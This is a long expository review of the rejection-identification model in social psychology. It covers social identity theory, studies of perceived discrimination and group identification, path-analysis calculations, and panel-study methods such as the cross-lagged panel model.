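# Rejection-identification and the effect of discrimination on group identity

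## Group identity and the question the model was built to answer

The rejection-identification model is a hypothesis in social psychology about devalued groups, which have lower status than a dominant group and regularly get worse treatment. In *Perceiving Pervasive Discrimination Among African Americans*, Branscombe, Schmitt and Harvey (1999) proposed that seeing the dominant group as rejecting them harms people but also leads them to identify more strongly with their own group, which reduces the harm. The proposal combined research on how group membership becomes part of a person's sense of self with research on self-esteem among the targets of prejudice, where the findings had not matched theorists' expectations.

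### Social identity

Much early research on hostility between groups looked for causes in individuals, such as a prejudiced personality or frustration that turned into aggression. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his associates instead attributed hostility to competition for things only one group could have, such as land, jobs or a trophy. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, accepted that competition breeds hostility but thought this explanation was incomplete. Members of subordinate groups often spoke well of the group above them and badly of their own, despite having material reasons for resentment. In the laboratory, people also favoured their own group when there was nothing to compete over.

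Their alternative, social identity theory, starts with the part of a person's self-image that comes from the social categories they feel they belong to. People want to think well of themselves, and the good or bad standing of their groups affects their self-image. That standing is relative because members judge their own group (the ingroup) by comparing it with particular other groups (outgroups) on the attributes that matter locally. Language matters a great deal in Wales or Belgium, for example, and according to the chapter, skin colour mattered more in the United States than in Hong Kong. People therefore want the comparison to favour their own group and try to make it do so.

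The minimal group experiment is the best-known demonstration of how little it takes to make a group. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) set out to remove self-interest and old hostility. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe the procedure in *Minimal Group Effect*. Boys of 14 and 15 looked at paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, and the experimenters privately told each boy which painter's admirers he belonged with. They had actually sorted the boys at random. No boy knew who else was in his group. Each then divided money between pairs of other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group label, but never awarded any to himself.

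The boys chose from tables of paired payments, one to a member of their own group and one to an outsider. Suppose one end of a table gives 7 points to the ingroup member and 1 to the outsider, the middle gives 13 to each, and the far end gives 19 to the ingroup member and 25 to the outsider. The far end gives the ingroup member the most points and has the highest combined total, while the near end gives that member the fewest points but a six-point lead. Fairness influenced the choices in these experiments, but Tajfel and Turner report that when participants favoured their own side, the size of the lead mattered more to them than the amount their side received. The favouritism persisted in a later version in which the experimenters openly assigned people to groups at random, so a supposed shared taste in art cannot explain it.

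Critics suggested that the boys had guessed what the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that interviews after the sessions found no shared idea of the proper way to behave, and that the few participants who had some inkling of the hypothesis did not always act on it. They also argued that merely mentioning groups could as easily have led people to share, or to conspire to take the experimenters' money, so if it makes them compete, that readiness to compete still needs explaining. This second answer is a good one, but the boys may still have been applying a norm of competition they had learned at school. Evidence from other countries suggests that culture influences the size of the effect. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 20 countries that found ingroup favouritism in all of them, in varying strength, and an earlier comparison in which Americans showed more of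 it than Japanese participants did.

It is less certain whether the effect is equally strong among members of devalued groups. Straka, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the generalizability of minimal group attitudes*, found it in a racially mixed sample of American children, with no significant difference between racial groups. When they analysed each group separately, the effect was clear in White children but not in Black children. Those analyses were exploratory, and they are weaker evidence of a racial difference than a significant difference between the groups would be. A more basic limit for understanding rejection is that no one in the experiment is rejected. It shows that people will favour a group on very thin grounds, but not what they do when another group treats theirs badly.

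Tajfel and Turner thought that how members of a low-status group respond to their position depends largely on whether they can leave the group. If talent or luck can get an individual into a higher-status group, members will tend to try, and this loosens their ties to those they leave behind. If they can't leave, they have to change how their group compares with others. They can compare the groups on something else, as some children did who had been given poor materials for building a hut and began building things around it. They can reverse the value of a trait, as the slogan "Black is beautiful" did, or compare themselves with a different group. They can also challenge the dominant group directly, which becomes more likely once its superiority seems both unfair and unstable.

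Branscombe and colleagues later cited social identity theory for the claim that recognising discrimination raises identification with the ingroup. The 1979 chapter that set out the theory is more conditional. It allows that some people respond to low status by distancing themselves from their group, and it treats continued identification as a condition for the group to start competing with the dominant one. The two positions are compatible if people who expect discrimination conclude that they cannot join the dominant group, which is roughly what Branscombe and colleagues argue.

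In 1987, Turner and other colleagues extended these ideas into self-categorization theory, which addresses when people think of themselves as members of a given group. The same woman may think of herself as an individual among her friends, as an engineer at a conference and as an American abroad, depending on which contrast is useful in that setting. When she thinks of herself as a group member, she sees herself less as a particular person and more as similar to the rest of the group, and the group's fortunes feel like her own. On this account, unequal treatment can itself prompt people to think in terms of groups. A waiter who serves every table except the one with Black customers gives those customers a reason to categorize everyone in the room, including themselves, by race.

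### Measuring identification and discrimination

Group identification is the extent to which a person sees a group as part of who they are. Researchers nearly always measure it by asking how strongly people agree with statements about the group's importance to their self-image, their ties to other members, or their feelings about being a member, such as pride or gladness. A person can be high on one of these and low on another. For example, a man may see his ethnicity as central to who he is but feel close to hardly anyone who shares it. He may also feel close to everyone who shares it and still wish he had been born into a different group.

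Studies differ in which of these they measure. Eccleston and Major (2006), in *Attributions to Discrimination and Self-Esteem*, defined identification as importance and measured it with four items. Branscombe and colleagues used 14 items from a measure of ethnic identity, among them "I feel a strong attachment towards my ethnic group", which is closer to ties. They counted gladness about one's memberships as a form of well-being, not as part of identification. In their sample, identification correlated at 0.47 with gladness about membership but only at 0.20 with personal self-esteem. A researcher who included gladness in the identification scale, and then correlated identification with feeling good about one's group, would partly be correlating the scale with itself.

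Perceived discrimination is a person's report that they, or their group, get worse treatment because of group membership. The report can be wrong, because people can miss discrimination that happens to them or suspect it where there was none. Branscombe and colleagues measured perceived discrimination in two ways among 139 African Americans. First, they described ten ambiguous setbacks and asked respondents how likely it was, from 0 to 100 percent, that racial prejudice would be the cause if each happened to them. Answers averaged 62 percent over all ten setbacks, 82 percent for an estate agent who shows houses only in exclusively Black areas, and 47 percent for a boss who says that others are doing the job better. Second, they used two items about the past, one of which was "I feel like I am personally a victim of society because of my race."

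The items in both scales are about the respondent, not about how society treats African Americans in general, although the theory behind the study concerns prejudice against one's group. A person can hold one belief without the other. For example, a woman may think that employers underpay women but that her own employer pays her fairly. The two beliefs may also relate differently to group identification, so a result obtained with one kind of item may not hold for the other.

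### The self-esteem puzzle

For much of the twentieth century, theorists thought it almost obvious that prejudice would lower its targets' self-esteem. If people learn who they are from how others see them, then those whom others look down on should think less of themselves. If self-esteem comes from feeling in control of one's life, then rejection by the group with most of the power should erode it. The psychologist Dorwin Cartwright wrote in 1950 that feelings of worthlessness tend to come from membership in "underprivileged or outcast groups". Tajfel and Turner held a version of this view, in which a settled and accepted hierarchy lowered the self-esteem of subordinate groups.

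In their 1989 article, "Social stigma and self-esteem", Jennifer Crocker and Brenda Major re-examined the data behind these predictions and argued that the expected gap in self-esteem between devalued and dominant groups rarely appeared. Later results varied by group. Eccleston and Major cite a 2002 review in which African Americans had higher self-esteem on average than White Americans, while Latino Americans had lower self-esteem than more valued groups. Belonging to a devalued group therefore does not reliably predict either higher or lower self-esteem.

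Crocker and Major proposed that belonging to a disadvantaged group gives people ways to protect themselves. They can compare themselves with others in their group, who face the same obstacles, rather than with the advantaged. They can care less about things their group tends to do badly at. And they can attribute a bad outcome to prejudice, which is the idea that became the centre of the debate. Suppose a woman gets a harsh report on an essay. If she thinks the evaluator is fair, she can learn something about her writing from it, but if she knows he has a low opinion of women, she can discount it because it mostly reflects his views.

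The direct evidence for this idea was thinner than its influence might suggest. In *Social Stigma*, Crocker, Voelkl and colleagues tested it in 1991 with two experiments. In the first, a fictitious male evaluator who appeared either sexist or not criticised or praised essays by 59 women. In the second, African American participants received feedback from a White evaluator who they believed either could or could not see them. According to Branscombe and colleagues, women who received negative feedback were in a better mood when they could attribute it to prejudice, but self-esteem did not differ significantly in either experiment. A 1975 study by Kenneth Dion had mixed results. Women who blamed discrimination for negative feedback tended to report higher self-esteem than those who did not, but women criticised by a man, which made discrimination a plausible explanation, reported lower self-esteem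 than women criticised by a woman.

Later experiments narrowed the claim. Overweight women who were turned down by an attractive man blamed their weight and felt worse for it, apparently because they thought rejection on those grounds was fair. So the person has to regard the explanation as unjust. How strongly she identifies with the group may also matter. In a 2003 experiment that Eccleston and Major describe, women had higher self-esteem after criticism from a sexist man than after criticism from a man who was not sexist, but only if they identified weakly with their gender. That makes sense if discounting works by moving the blame away from oneself, because being disliked as a woman is still personal for someone who identifies strongly as one.

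Branscombe and colleagues saw a gap in this work, which concerned only single bad outcomes. They accepted that blaming prejudice might protect someone who meets one biased evaluator, as long as the bias seems temporary. But when a person blames prejudice for poor service in a restaurant, a failed job interview, a refused flat and a speeding ticket, the explanation may spare her some self-blame each time, but it also gives her reason to expect more of the same from people with more power than she has, for a reason she cannot change. Research on other misfortunes had already found that people who attribute them to lasting causes become hopeless and resigned. Crocker and Major's account did not explain how people in that position keep their self-esteem. The rejection-identification model proposes that they turn to their own group for the acceptance that the dominant group withholds.

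Eccleston and Major later found some support for the worry about pervasive prejudice. They gave 160 Latino students five of Branscombe's ten setbacks, then asked them to assume that discrimination had caused each one and to rate what that would mean for them. Blaming discrimination had no direct link to self-esteem. But students who blamed it more also tended to see it as more severe and as affecting more areas of their lives, and those who saw it that way had lower self-esteem. Identification had no direct link to self-esteem in this sample either, which does not fit well with the idea that identification repairs the damage. Students who identified more with their ethnic group also blamed discrimination more. This may be because rejection pushes people towards their group, or because people who already care about their group are quicker to see an ambiguous slight as prejudice. Eccleston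 and Major cite experiments that support each explanation.

How well a study can distinguish between those readings depends on its design. A one-time survey can show that perceived discrimination and identification are correlated, but not which causes the other, or whether something else, such as upbringing, causes both. A panel study, in which researchers question the same people several times, can show whether perceived discrimination predicts a later change in identification, though a third factor that changes over the same months may still be causing both. An experiment in which researchers randomly assign people to expect rejection or not can establish cause, but only for the mild, brief rejection they can create in a laboratory, which is very different from a lifetime of rejection.

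## The rejection-identification model and the survey evidence

According to the rejection-identification model, people who perceive discrimination against their group come to identify with it more strongly, and identifying with the group improves their well-being.

Either claim could be true without the other. People might turn to their group after a rejection and feel no better for it, perhaps because they half believe what outsiders say about the group. Or identifying with a group might improve people's well-being whether or not anybody rejects them, as it seems to for fans of a sports team, while discrimination has no effect on how strongly they identify.

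Branscombe and colleagues expected both to be true. People who cannot join the dominant group can still find acceptance in their own, and once they identify with it, they can judge themselves by its standards instead of the dominant group's. Branscombe and colleagues also predicted that people who perceive discrimination would be more hostile to the dominant group. They limited these predictions to prejudice that its targets regard as unfair and widespread.

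### The 1999 survey

The 139 African Americans who filled in the questionnaire had an average age of 22 among those who reported it. About half were psychology students who took part for course credit, and the researchers recruited the rest through the Black Student Union, local churches and similar organisations. Members of a Black students' organisation probably identify with their group more than the average student does, and they may also discuss discrimination more. If so, combining them with psychology students could create a correlation between perceived discrimination and identification even if neither influenced the other.

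The researchers had first asked 34 other members of the Black Student Union how legitimate each of the ten imagined setbacks would be if racial prejudice had caused it. Ratings averaged 1.87 on a scale from 1 (very illegitimate) to 5, so the setbacks met the condition that people see the prejudice as unfair.

Besides perceived discrimination and identification, the main questionnaire measured self-esteem and how often respondents felt negative emotions such as sadness and helplessness. Two short scales measured how worthy they felt as members of their social groups and how glad they were to belong to them. Ten more items measured hostility toward White people.

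Respondents who felt they had already lost opportunities because of their race identified somewhat more with African Americans (a correlation of 0.26). But expecting prejudice to cause ten possible future setbacks did not correlate significantly with identification (0.09). This fits the theory poorly, because the question about future setbacks better measures whether someone sees prejudice as pervasive. Neither measure of discrimination correlated significantly with any measure of well-being.

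Branscombe and colleagues proposed that the correlations with well-being were weak because the harm of discrimination and the benefit of identification partly cancel out. To estimate the two effects separately, they used structural equation modelling, in which a researcher draws a diagram with arrows from supposed causes to their effects. A computer program then estimates the strength of each arrow and calculates how closely the whole diagram reproduces the correlations in the data. The diagram can also include underlying factors, which the program infers from what several measures have in common. Here the two discrimination measures formed a single factor. Self-esteem and negative emotions formed a factor for personal well-being, and the two scales about belonging formed one for collective well-being.

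The researchers' model had arrows from perceived discrimination to identification, hostility and both kinds of well-being, and from identification to both kinds of well-being. It closely reproduced the correlations in data from the 130 people analyzed, with a fit index of 0.985, where 1 is the best possible fit and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Every arrow was statistically significant and had the predicted sign. Even counting the benefit from identification, respondents who perceived more discrimination were worse off overall. The total effect of perceived discrimination was −0.26 on personal well-being and −0.16 on collective well-being.

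### Direct and indirect effects

The total effect in such a diagram is the sum of a direct effect and an indirect one. A survey from Belgium is a convenient example because all the numbers are available. Bourguignon, Seron and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived group and personal discrimination*, questioned 269 African immigrants about discrimination, identification with Africans and self-esteem. They found a path of 0.18 from personal discrimination to identification. This means that a person one standard deviation above the average in perceived discrimination was, other things equal, 0.18 standard deviations above the average in identification. The path from identification to self-esteem was 0.17. The indirect effect is the product of the two:

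0.18 × 0.17 = 0.03

The direct path from personal discrimination to self-esteem was −0.20, so the total effect is:

−0.20 + 0.03 = −0.17

This matches the −0.17 that Bourguignon and colleagues found when they left out identification. If the direct harm had been only −0.03, the total would have been zero, and a researcher who looked only at the total would have concluded that discrimination was unrelated to self-esteem.

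The same calculation works for 178 women Bourguignon and colleagues also surveyed, and for 220 American students in *Perceiving Discrimination Against One's Gender Group has Different Implications for Well-Being* (Schmitt, Branscombe and colleagues, 2002). The American study measured a broader outcome that included depression, anxiety and satisfaction with life.

| Sample | Discrimination to identification | Identification to well-being | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total effect |
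|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African immigrants in Belgium | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.03 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Women in Belgium | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Women students in the United States | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.18 | −0.15 |

In these samples, identification offsets only 15 to 20 percent of the direct harm, and in both Belgian samples the indirect effect narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The indirect effect is the product of two paths, so when both are fractions it is smaller than either. Even if both paths were 0.4, which would be strong for this kind of research, the indirect effect would be only 0.16.

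Researchers often call identification a "buffer", which can also mean that discrimination does less harm to people who identify strongly. In the calculation above, however, a given increase in perceived discrimination lowers everyone's well-being by the same amount, and stronger identification separately raises it. Branscombe and colleagues tested whether the relation between discrimination and well-being depended on how strongly respondents identified, and found no significant evidence that it did.

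### Rival explanations

Branscombe and colleagues also tested models with different causal paths. The main alternatives all fitted the data well, so the researchers judged each one by whether the paths unique to it were statistically significant and had the predicted sign.

Crocker and Major had suggested that people who identify strongly with a group are quicker to blame prejudice. To test this, Branscombe and colleagues fitted a model in which discrimination and identification could influence each other. The path from discrimination to identification stayed significant, while the reverse path was only 0.06 and not significant. This is some evidence about direction, but estimating two opposing paths from data collected at one time depends heavily on assumptions about the rest of the model. The new model must also have differed from the original in some other way, because the chi-square statistic,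 where lower is better, rose from 17.67 to 20.66, and adding a path should never worsen a model's fit.

Another alternative was discounting, the idea that people protect their self-esteem by blaming prejudice instead of themselves. A model with paths only from perceived discrimination to well-being gave coefficients of −0.15 and −0.19. Neither was significant, but discounting would require them to be positive. This counts against the idea that seeing prejudice everywhere protects people, though it does not test whether blaming prejudice for a single bad outcome does.

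The researchers also considered whether unhappy people might be more likely to think that others are against them. They reversed the model so that personal well-being influenced perceived discrimination, and got a path of −0.24. They rejected this explanation because the path was not significant. But −0.24 is close to the total effect of −0.26 in their own model, and with only 130 people, a real effect can fail to reach significance. More complicated versions, some of which included identification, gave similar results. The survey gave little support to the idea that unhappiness comes first, but it was too small to rule it out.

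### Which groups should respond this way

Members of dominant groups sometimes report discrimination too. Schmitt and colleagues predicted that such reports would neither harm their well-being nor make them identify more with their group, because discrimination has a different meaning for them. In earlier studies, men gave examples such as having to pay on dates or being more likely to get a speeding ticket, while women mentioned unequal pay and the fear of sexual assault. Women also reported discrimination in more areas of life, which makes discrimination harder for them to avoid. Because men hold more positions of power, a man whom some women treat badly has little reason to conclude that society as a whole looks down on men.

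To test this, Schmitt and colleagues surveyed 220 women and 203 men in an introductory psychology course. On a scale from 1 to 8, women rated their own gender's disadvantages at 6.16 on average and men rated theirs at 3.85. The model fitted the women's answers. Among the men, perceived discrimination predicted neither identification nor well-being. Men who identified more with their gender did report better well-being, so their answers supported only the model's claim that identification is good for people.

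The contrast between women and men is less clear in the individual correlations. Women who thought men were privileged tended to identify more with women, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.27 for the four identification items, but men who thought women were privileged also tended to identify more with men (0.11 to 0.22). Men who reported more personal experience of discrimination were more depressed (0.23) and less satisfied with life (−0.19), and both correlations were slightly stronger than the women's. This pattern did not appear with the combined discrimination factor, which mixed personal experience with beliefs about the whole group. The study therefore better supports the narrower conclusion that men's general belief that society mistreats men has little to do with how they feel, and does not show that discrimination leaves men unharmed.

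This study's measure of identification is also a problem, because all four items were about feelings, such as liking being a member of one's gender group and being proud of it. These feelings are close to the gladness that the 1999 survey counted as well-being. A cheerful person may rate both her gender and her life highly, which would produce some of the path from identification to well-being even if identification did nothing to protect her.

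Age provides a different test of the model because membership in some low-status age groups is temporary. Young adults and old people both tend to have lower status than the middle-aged, but young adults leave their group as they age. Garstka, Schmitt and colleagues (2004), in *How young and older adults differ in their responses*, therefore expected the model to hold for older adults but not for young ones. Both the young adults, aged 17 to 25, and the older adults, who were over 64, saw themselves as targets of ageism, according to Lewis-Jones (2007), in *Young, old feel effects of ageism*, an article in the University of Kansas student newspaper. Only the older adults showed harm to their self-esteem and sense of control. Bourguignon and colleagues count the study among those that support the model. However, it does not show that permanence explains the difference, because discrimination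 against older people may also be more serious.

Most international students acquire that group membership only when they arrive. Schmitt, Spears and Branscombe (2003), in *Constructing a minority group identity out of shared rejection*, asked such students about prejudice at their host university. Those who perceived more of it identified more with other international students, and this partly made up for the harm to their self-esteem. They did not identify more with their home countries, which suggests that people turn to the category on which others reject them rather than to any group they belong to. Upbringing is also a less likely explanation here, since few people grow up thinking of themselves as international students. But students who spend most of their time with other foreigners might both identify with them more and hear more about prejudice.

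### Discrimination against oneself and against one's group

Bourguignon and colleagues separately measured people's beliefs about discrimination against themselves and against their group. For example, they asked the African immigrants whether Africans face more obstacles than native Belgians, and whether they themselves had faced difficulties because they were African. Both the immigrants and the women in the other sample saw more discrimination against their group than against themselves. The gap was larger among the women, whose averages on a seven-point scale were 4.59 for their group and 3.05 for themselves.

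Only personal discrimination predicted identification. Once Bourguignon and colleagues took it into account, the path from group discrimination to identification was −0.03 for the immigrants and 0.02 for the women. People who reported more personal discrimination had lower self-esteem, while people who saw more discrimination against their group had higher self-esteem, with a path of 0.20 in both samples.

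Bourguignon and colleagues suggested three reasons why thinking society mistreats one's group goes with feeling better about oneself. It may make people feel less alone, it may let them blame themselves less for their position, or they may compare themselves with the rest of their group and conclude that they have done well despite the mistreatment. The last explanation fits the analysis well, because if two women report the same amount of personal discrimination, the one who sees more discrimination against women in general also thinks she has got off more lightly than other women.

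In both samples, identification also explained less of the masking than did the belief that the whole group suffers discrimination. Among the immigrants, personal discrimination had a correlation of only −0.07 with self-esteem. The relation strengthened to −0.17 when the researchers took group discrimination into account, and to −0.20 when they added identification. The women's figures were −0.06, −0.14 and −0.18.

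The American women in the study by Schmitt and colleagues showed nearly the reverse pattern. Their personal experience of discrimination was unrelated to all four identification items, and the link with identification came mostly from their belief that men are privileged. One possible reason is that the American items were about pride and liking, while Bourguignon and colleagues described their own as mainly about whether people see themselves as members. They thought such differences might explain why earlier results conflicted on which kind of discrimination goes with identification. If they are right, the claim that discrimination raises identification needs to specify both the kind of discrimination and the kind of identification.

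### Whether identification protects well-being

Eccleston and Major's survey of Latino students supports the first of the model's claims better than the second. The correlation between blaming discrimination and identification was 0.33, larger than either of the corresponding correlations in the 1999 survey. But the correlation between identification and self-esteem was only 0.10, which was not significant.

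This contradicts the other surveys less than it might seem to. With 160 people, the margin of error for a correlation of 0.10 runs from slightly below zero to about 0.25, which includes the paths of 0.17 to 0.20 in the table above. Eccleston and Major also defined identification as importance, which may be less protective than ties or liking. They cite an experiment in which women for whom gender was more important had lower self-esteem when faced with discrimination against women, while liking for the group made no difference.

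Eccleston and Major also compared diagrams. In one, identification led students to blame discrimination. Blaming discrimination then led them to see it as severe and far-reaching, which lowered their self-esteem. This diagram fitted the data very well. In another, closer to the rejection-identification model, blaming discrimination raised identification, which was supposed to make discrimination seem less harmful. It fitted badly, scoring 0.76 on the index where researchers want at least 0.90, and students who identified more saw discrimination as more harmful.

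That comparison is weaker evidence about direction than it seems. The badly fitting diagram had no arrow from blaming discrimination to seeing it as severe, although the two were clearly related (a path of about 0.36 in the other diagram). Leaving out a strong relation will worsen the fit whichever way the arrow between discrimination and identification points. The omission may also explain why identification seemed to make students see discrimination as more severe. When Eccleston and Major included both identification and blaming discrimination as predictors in a third diagram, identification no longer had a significant relation with how severe students thought discrimination was.

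The third diagram showed a possible sign of real buffering. Students who blamed discrimination more also tended to see it as more severe, and this link was stronger among those who identified weakly with their group (0.49) than among those who identified strongly (0.22). The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and Eccleston and Major warned against overinterpreting it.

Identification may also help some groups more than others. African Americans and women can find things to be proud of in their group's culture or history. Bourguignon and colleagues doubted that unemployed or obese people could do the same, because those groups are defined by something that most people regard as bad. Schmitt and colleagues added that people who accept the inequality as legitimate are unlikely to turn to their group. The surveys described here mostly concern groups whose members have good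 reasons to reject the dominant group's opinion of them, and the model is most likely to hold for such groups.

### What one-time surveys cannot establish

In the study by Schmitt and colleagues, a model with identification placed first fitted the women's data equally well. In that version, the path from identification to perceived discrimination is 0.17, and the paths to well-being are 0.20 from identification and −0.18 from discrimination. These are the same values as in the table, with one arrow reversed. Because the model has three factors and an arrow between each pair, reversing this arrow does not change the fit, so fit alone cannot distinguish the two versions, however large the sample.

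The choice between the two versions still matters to someone who wants to help women cope. If discrimination comes first, identification makes up for some of its harm. If identification comes first, it improves women's well-being directly but also makes them notice more discrimination, which reduces that benefit by 0.17 × 0.18 = 0.03.

Schmitt and colleagues defended their version by asking why identification would lead women, but not men, to perceive discrimination. But a woman who cares about how society treats women will find more discrimination to notice than a man who cares about how it treats men, so the different results for women and men fit either causal direction.

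Upbringing could produce the same correlations if parents who teach their children to be proud of their ethnicity also teach them to recognise racism. The format of the questionnaires could also contribute. In the American study of women and men, agreeing with a discrimination item always meant reporting more discrimination, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would have scored higher on both discrimination and identification.

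The model also describes change within a person, whereas a one-time survey compares different people. Women who perceive more discrimination than other women may identify more with their gender, even if an individual woman's identification does not rise when she starts to perceive more discrimination. Testing whether it rises requires a panel study or an experiment.

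## Panel studies of which comes first

In the rejection-identification model, people perceive discrimination and then identify more strongly with their group. Researchers call the reverse order the identification-attribution model, in which people who already identify strongly later report more discrimination.

Besides being quicker to suspect prejudice, strong identifiers may know more about it. A teenager who reads about the history of her ethnic group learns what discrimination looks like, and may recognise it in a remark she would once have ignored. Strong identifiers may also report more discrimination because they experience more of it. *The dynamics of ethnic discrimination, identities, and outgroup attitudes* (Jasinskaja-Lahti, Mähönen and Ketokivi, 2012) cites research in which members of the majority could tell how strongly minority members identified with their group, and reacted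 more negatively to those who identified more strongly.

An early panel result supported the view that identity comes first. In *The role of racial identity in perceived racial discrimination* (2003), Sellers and Shelton found that African Americans who saw race as more central to their identity reported more racial discrimination later, even after the researchers controlled for earlier reports.

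### The cross-lagged panel model

Most panel studies of this question control for earlier answers with a cross-lagged panel model. It predicts each variable from both variables at the previous wave of questionnaires:

Identification at wave 2 = a × identification at wave 1 + b × discrimination at wave 1 + error

Discrimination at wave 2 = c × discrimination at wave 1 + d × identification at wave 1 + error

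The coefficients a and c measure how far people keep their relative positions between waves. The rejection-identification model predicts that b is positive. If two students identify equally strongly in autumn but one reports more discrimination, she should identify more strongly by spring. The identification-attribution model predicts that d is positive, so if two students report equal discrimination in autumn, the one who identifies more strongly should report more discrimination by spring. b and d can both be positive, in which case discrimination and identification reinforce each other.

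Later answers cannot cause earlier ones, so a panel study has an advantage over a one-time survey. But the cross-lagged panel model still compares different people. In *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015) used simulations to show that the model can produce spurious results when people differ in stable ways that it ignores.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that every student has a usual level of identification and a usual level of perceived discrimination, and that neither ever affects the other. The usual levels correlate at 0.5, perhaps because of upbringing. Each answer also depends on passing moods, so that only 60 percent of the variation in answers comes from the usual levels. Discrimination and identification will then correlate at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, whether the researcher measures them in the same wave or in different ones,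 and each variable will correlate with itself across waves at 0.60. The standard formula for a regression with two predictors gives:

b = (0.30 − 0.60 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.30²) = 0.13

By symmetry, d is also 0.13. A researcher would conclude that discrimination and identification reinforce each other, although by assumption neither affects the other. This happens because a student's identification in autumn is only a rough guide to her usual level. Her report of discrimination gives more information about that level, so it helps to predict her identification in spring.

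Hamaker and colleagues' alternative, now known as the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, estimates each person's average and analyzes only departures from it. It tests whether a student who reports more discrimination than is usual for her goes on to identify more strongly than is usual for her. This is closer to what the rejection-identification model claims, and the result can even have the opposite sign from a comparison between people. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression*, a reanalysis of research on a different topic, notes that the method needs at least three waves and does not remove the influence of other things that change over time. For example, a student who moves to a more segregated school may meet more hostility and also make more friends from her own group, and the effect of the move could then look like an effect of the hostility.

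Some researchers still defend the older model, arguing that many psychological theories concern lasting differences between people, which the newer models set aside (Hamaker, 2023, *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*). This argument has some force here because the rejection-identification model is about prejudice that people see as pervasive. If years of rejection have permanently raised a woman's group identification, her usual level already includes the effect, and a study of changes around that level will miss it. But the older model cannot tell whether rejection or upbringing produced the lasting difference.

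### Ethnic identification over time

The clearest panel evidence for the rejection-identification model comes from international students, among whom one-time surveys had already found the predicted correlation. Ramos, Cassidy and colleagues (2012), in *A longitudinal investigation of the rejection-identification hypothesis*, followed 113 of them for two years. They concluded that perceived discrimination increased identification with the minority group, but that identification did not increase perceived discrimination. They measured three aspects of identification separately and found that discrimination specifically affected the cognitive ones, which are about how much people think of themselves as group members rather than how they feel about it. Bourguignon and colleagues, who had used mainly cognitive items in Belgium, also found a link between identification and personal discrimination.

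The evidence that identification had no effect is weaker. A study of 113 students will usually miss a path as small as 0.10, and most of the cross-lagged paths in this literature are about that size or smaller.

A much larger study found effects in both directions. Stronge, Sengupta and colleagues (2015), in *Perceived Discrimination Predicts Increased Support for Political Rights and Life Satisfaction*, used a national probability sample of Māori, the indigenous people of New Zealand. In a one-time survey of 1,981 people, those who perceived more discrimination were less satisfied with their lives, but they also identified more strongly as Māori, which was associated with greater satisfaction. They also supported Māori political rights more, partly because they identified more strongly. The study found the same pattern in panel data from 1,373 people, along with several paths that ran both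 ways between discrimination, identification, well-being and political support. A national random sample avoids the problem of recruiting through student organisations, but it does not remove stable differences between people, which would also produce paths in both directions.

Studies of Hispanic adolescents in the United States give the rejection-identification model less support. In *Examining the Temporal Order of Ethnic Identity and Perceived Discrimination*, Gonzales-Backen, Meca and colleagues (2018) tested both causal orders among 302 immigrants in Miami and Los Angeles, who were 14 or 15 on average when the study began. A year later, those who had explored their ethnicity more, for instance by learning about their group's history and customs, reported more discrimination, while those who had felt a stronger sense of belonging to their ethnic group reported less.

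Gonzales-Backen and colleagues interpreted this as support for the identification-attribution model. That interpretation is fair for exploration, but a person can explore an identity without feeling strongly attached to it. Belonging is closer to what most researchers mean by group identification, and its path had the opposite sign from the one the model predicts. Teenagers with a secure sense of belonging may be less likely to take an ambiguous remark as a slight, or they may spend more time among people who do not slight them.

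Discrimination may even make people feel worse about their group. *Within-Person Fluctuations in Ethnic–Racial Affect and Discrimination-Based Stress* reports on yearly surveys of Mexican-origin adolescents over six years. When an adolescent's reports of discrimination rose, that adolescent tended to feel less positive about being Mexican a year later and less sure what it meant. Because the study looked at change within each person, stable differences in upbringing or personality cannot easily explain the result. The result is the opposite of the rejection-identification model's first claim, and the study is one of the best-designed tests of that claim.

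Seaton, Yip and Sellers (2009) found similar evidence in *A Longitudinal Examination of Racial Identity and Racial Discrimination*, for which they questioned 219 African American adolescents, aged 14 to 18, at three points in time. Those who perceived more discrimination at the first point later thought that society had a lower opinion of African Americans. Among the older adolescents, more discrimination at the second point also predicted that they themselves would have a lower opinion of African Americans at the third. The rejection-identification model depends on people being able to reject the dominant group's opinion of them, but some of these teenagers seem to have partly accepted it.

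The effect may also depend on who discriminates. In *The costs of peer ethnic discrimination*, Karataş, Vietze and colleagues (2026) surveyed 280 secondary school students in north-eastern Italy whose families came from 53 countries. They asked the students three times within 13 weeks about unfair treatment by other students and negative feelings towards their own ethnic group. Students who reported more discrimination had more negative feelings about their group at the next survey, with standardised paths of 0.14 in both intervals. Those with more negative feelings also reported more discrimination at the next survey (0.12 and 0.13). Karataş and colleagues cite an American study of early adolescents in which discrimination lowered positive feelings about the ethnic group only when it came from peers. Teenagers who want their classmates' approval may find it harder to dismiss their opinions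 than a shopkeeper's.

Karataş and colleagues used the ordinary cross-lagged model, and their correlations suggest that stable differences between students are a problem for it. Reports of discrimination correlated at 0.48 between the first two waves and at 0.59 between the last two. If the first wave influenced the third only through the second, the correlation between the first and third should be about 0.48 × 0.59 = 0.28. It was 0.47, and measurement error would raise the expected figure only to about 0.36. Some students probably reported more discrimination than others throughout, and the same students may have felt worse about their ethnicity throughout. Negative feelings were also rare, averaging about 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 4, so a small number of unhappy students may have strongly influenced the results.

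These findings conflict less if discrimination has different effects on how much people think about their ethnicity and how they feel about it. International students thought of themselves more as group members. Karataş and colleagues cite two studies of young people who experienced more discrimination, one in which Latino adolescents later saw their ethnicity as more important and another in which minority youth later explored their ethnicity more. The results for feelings are mostly negative, with exceptions such as a study Karataş and colleagues cite in which discrimination increased positive feelings among male adolescents. Age may also explain some of the difference, since most of the negative results come from teenagers, while Stronge and colleagues sampled a whole population.

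If the distinction between thoughts and feelings is right, discrimination can strengthen group identity, as in the model, without that stronger identity improving well-being. A boy who thinks about his ethnicity more often because classmates mock it, and who likes it less, is unlikely to feel better as a result.

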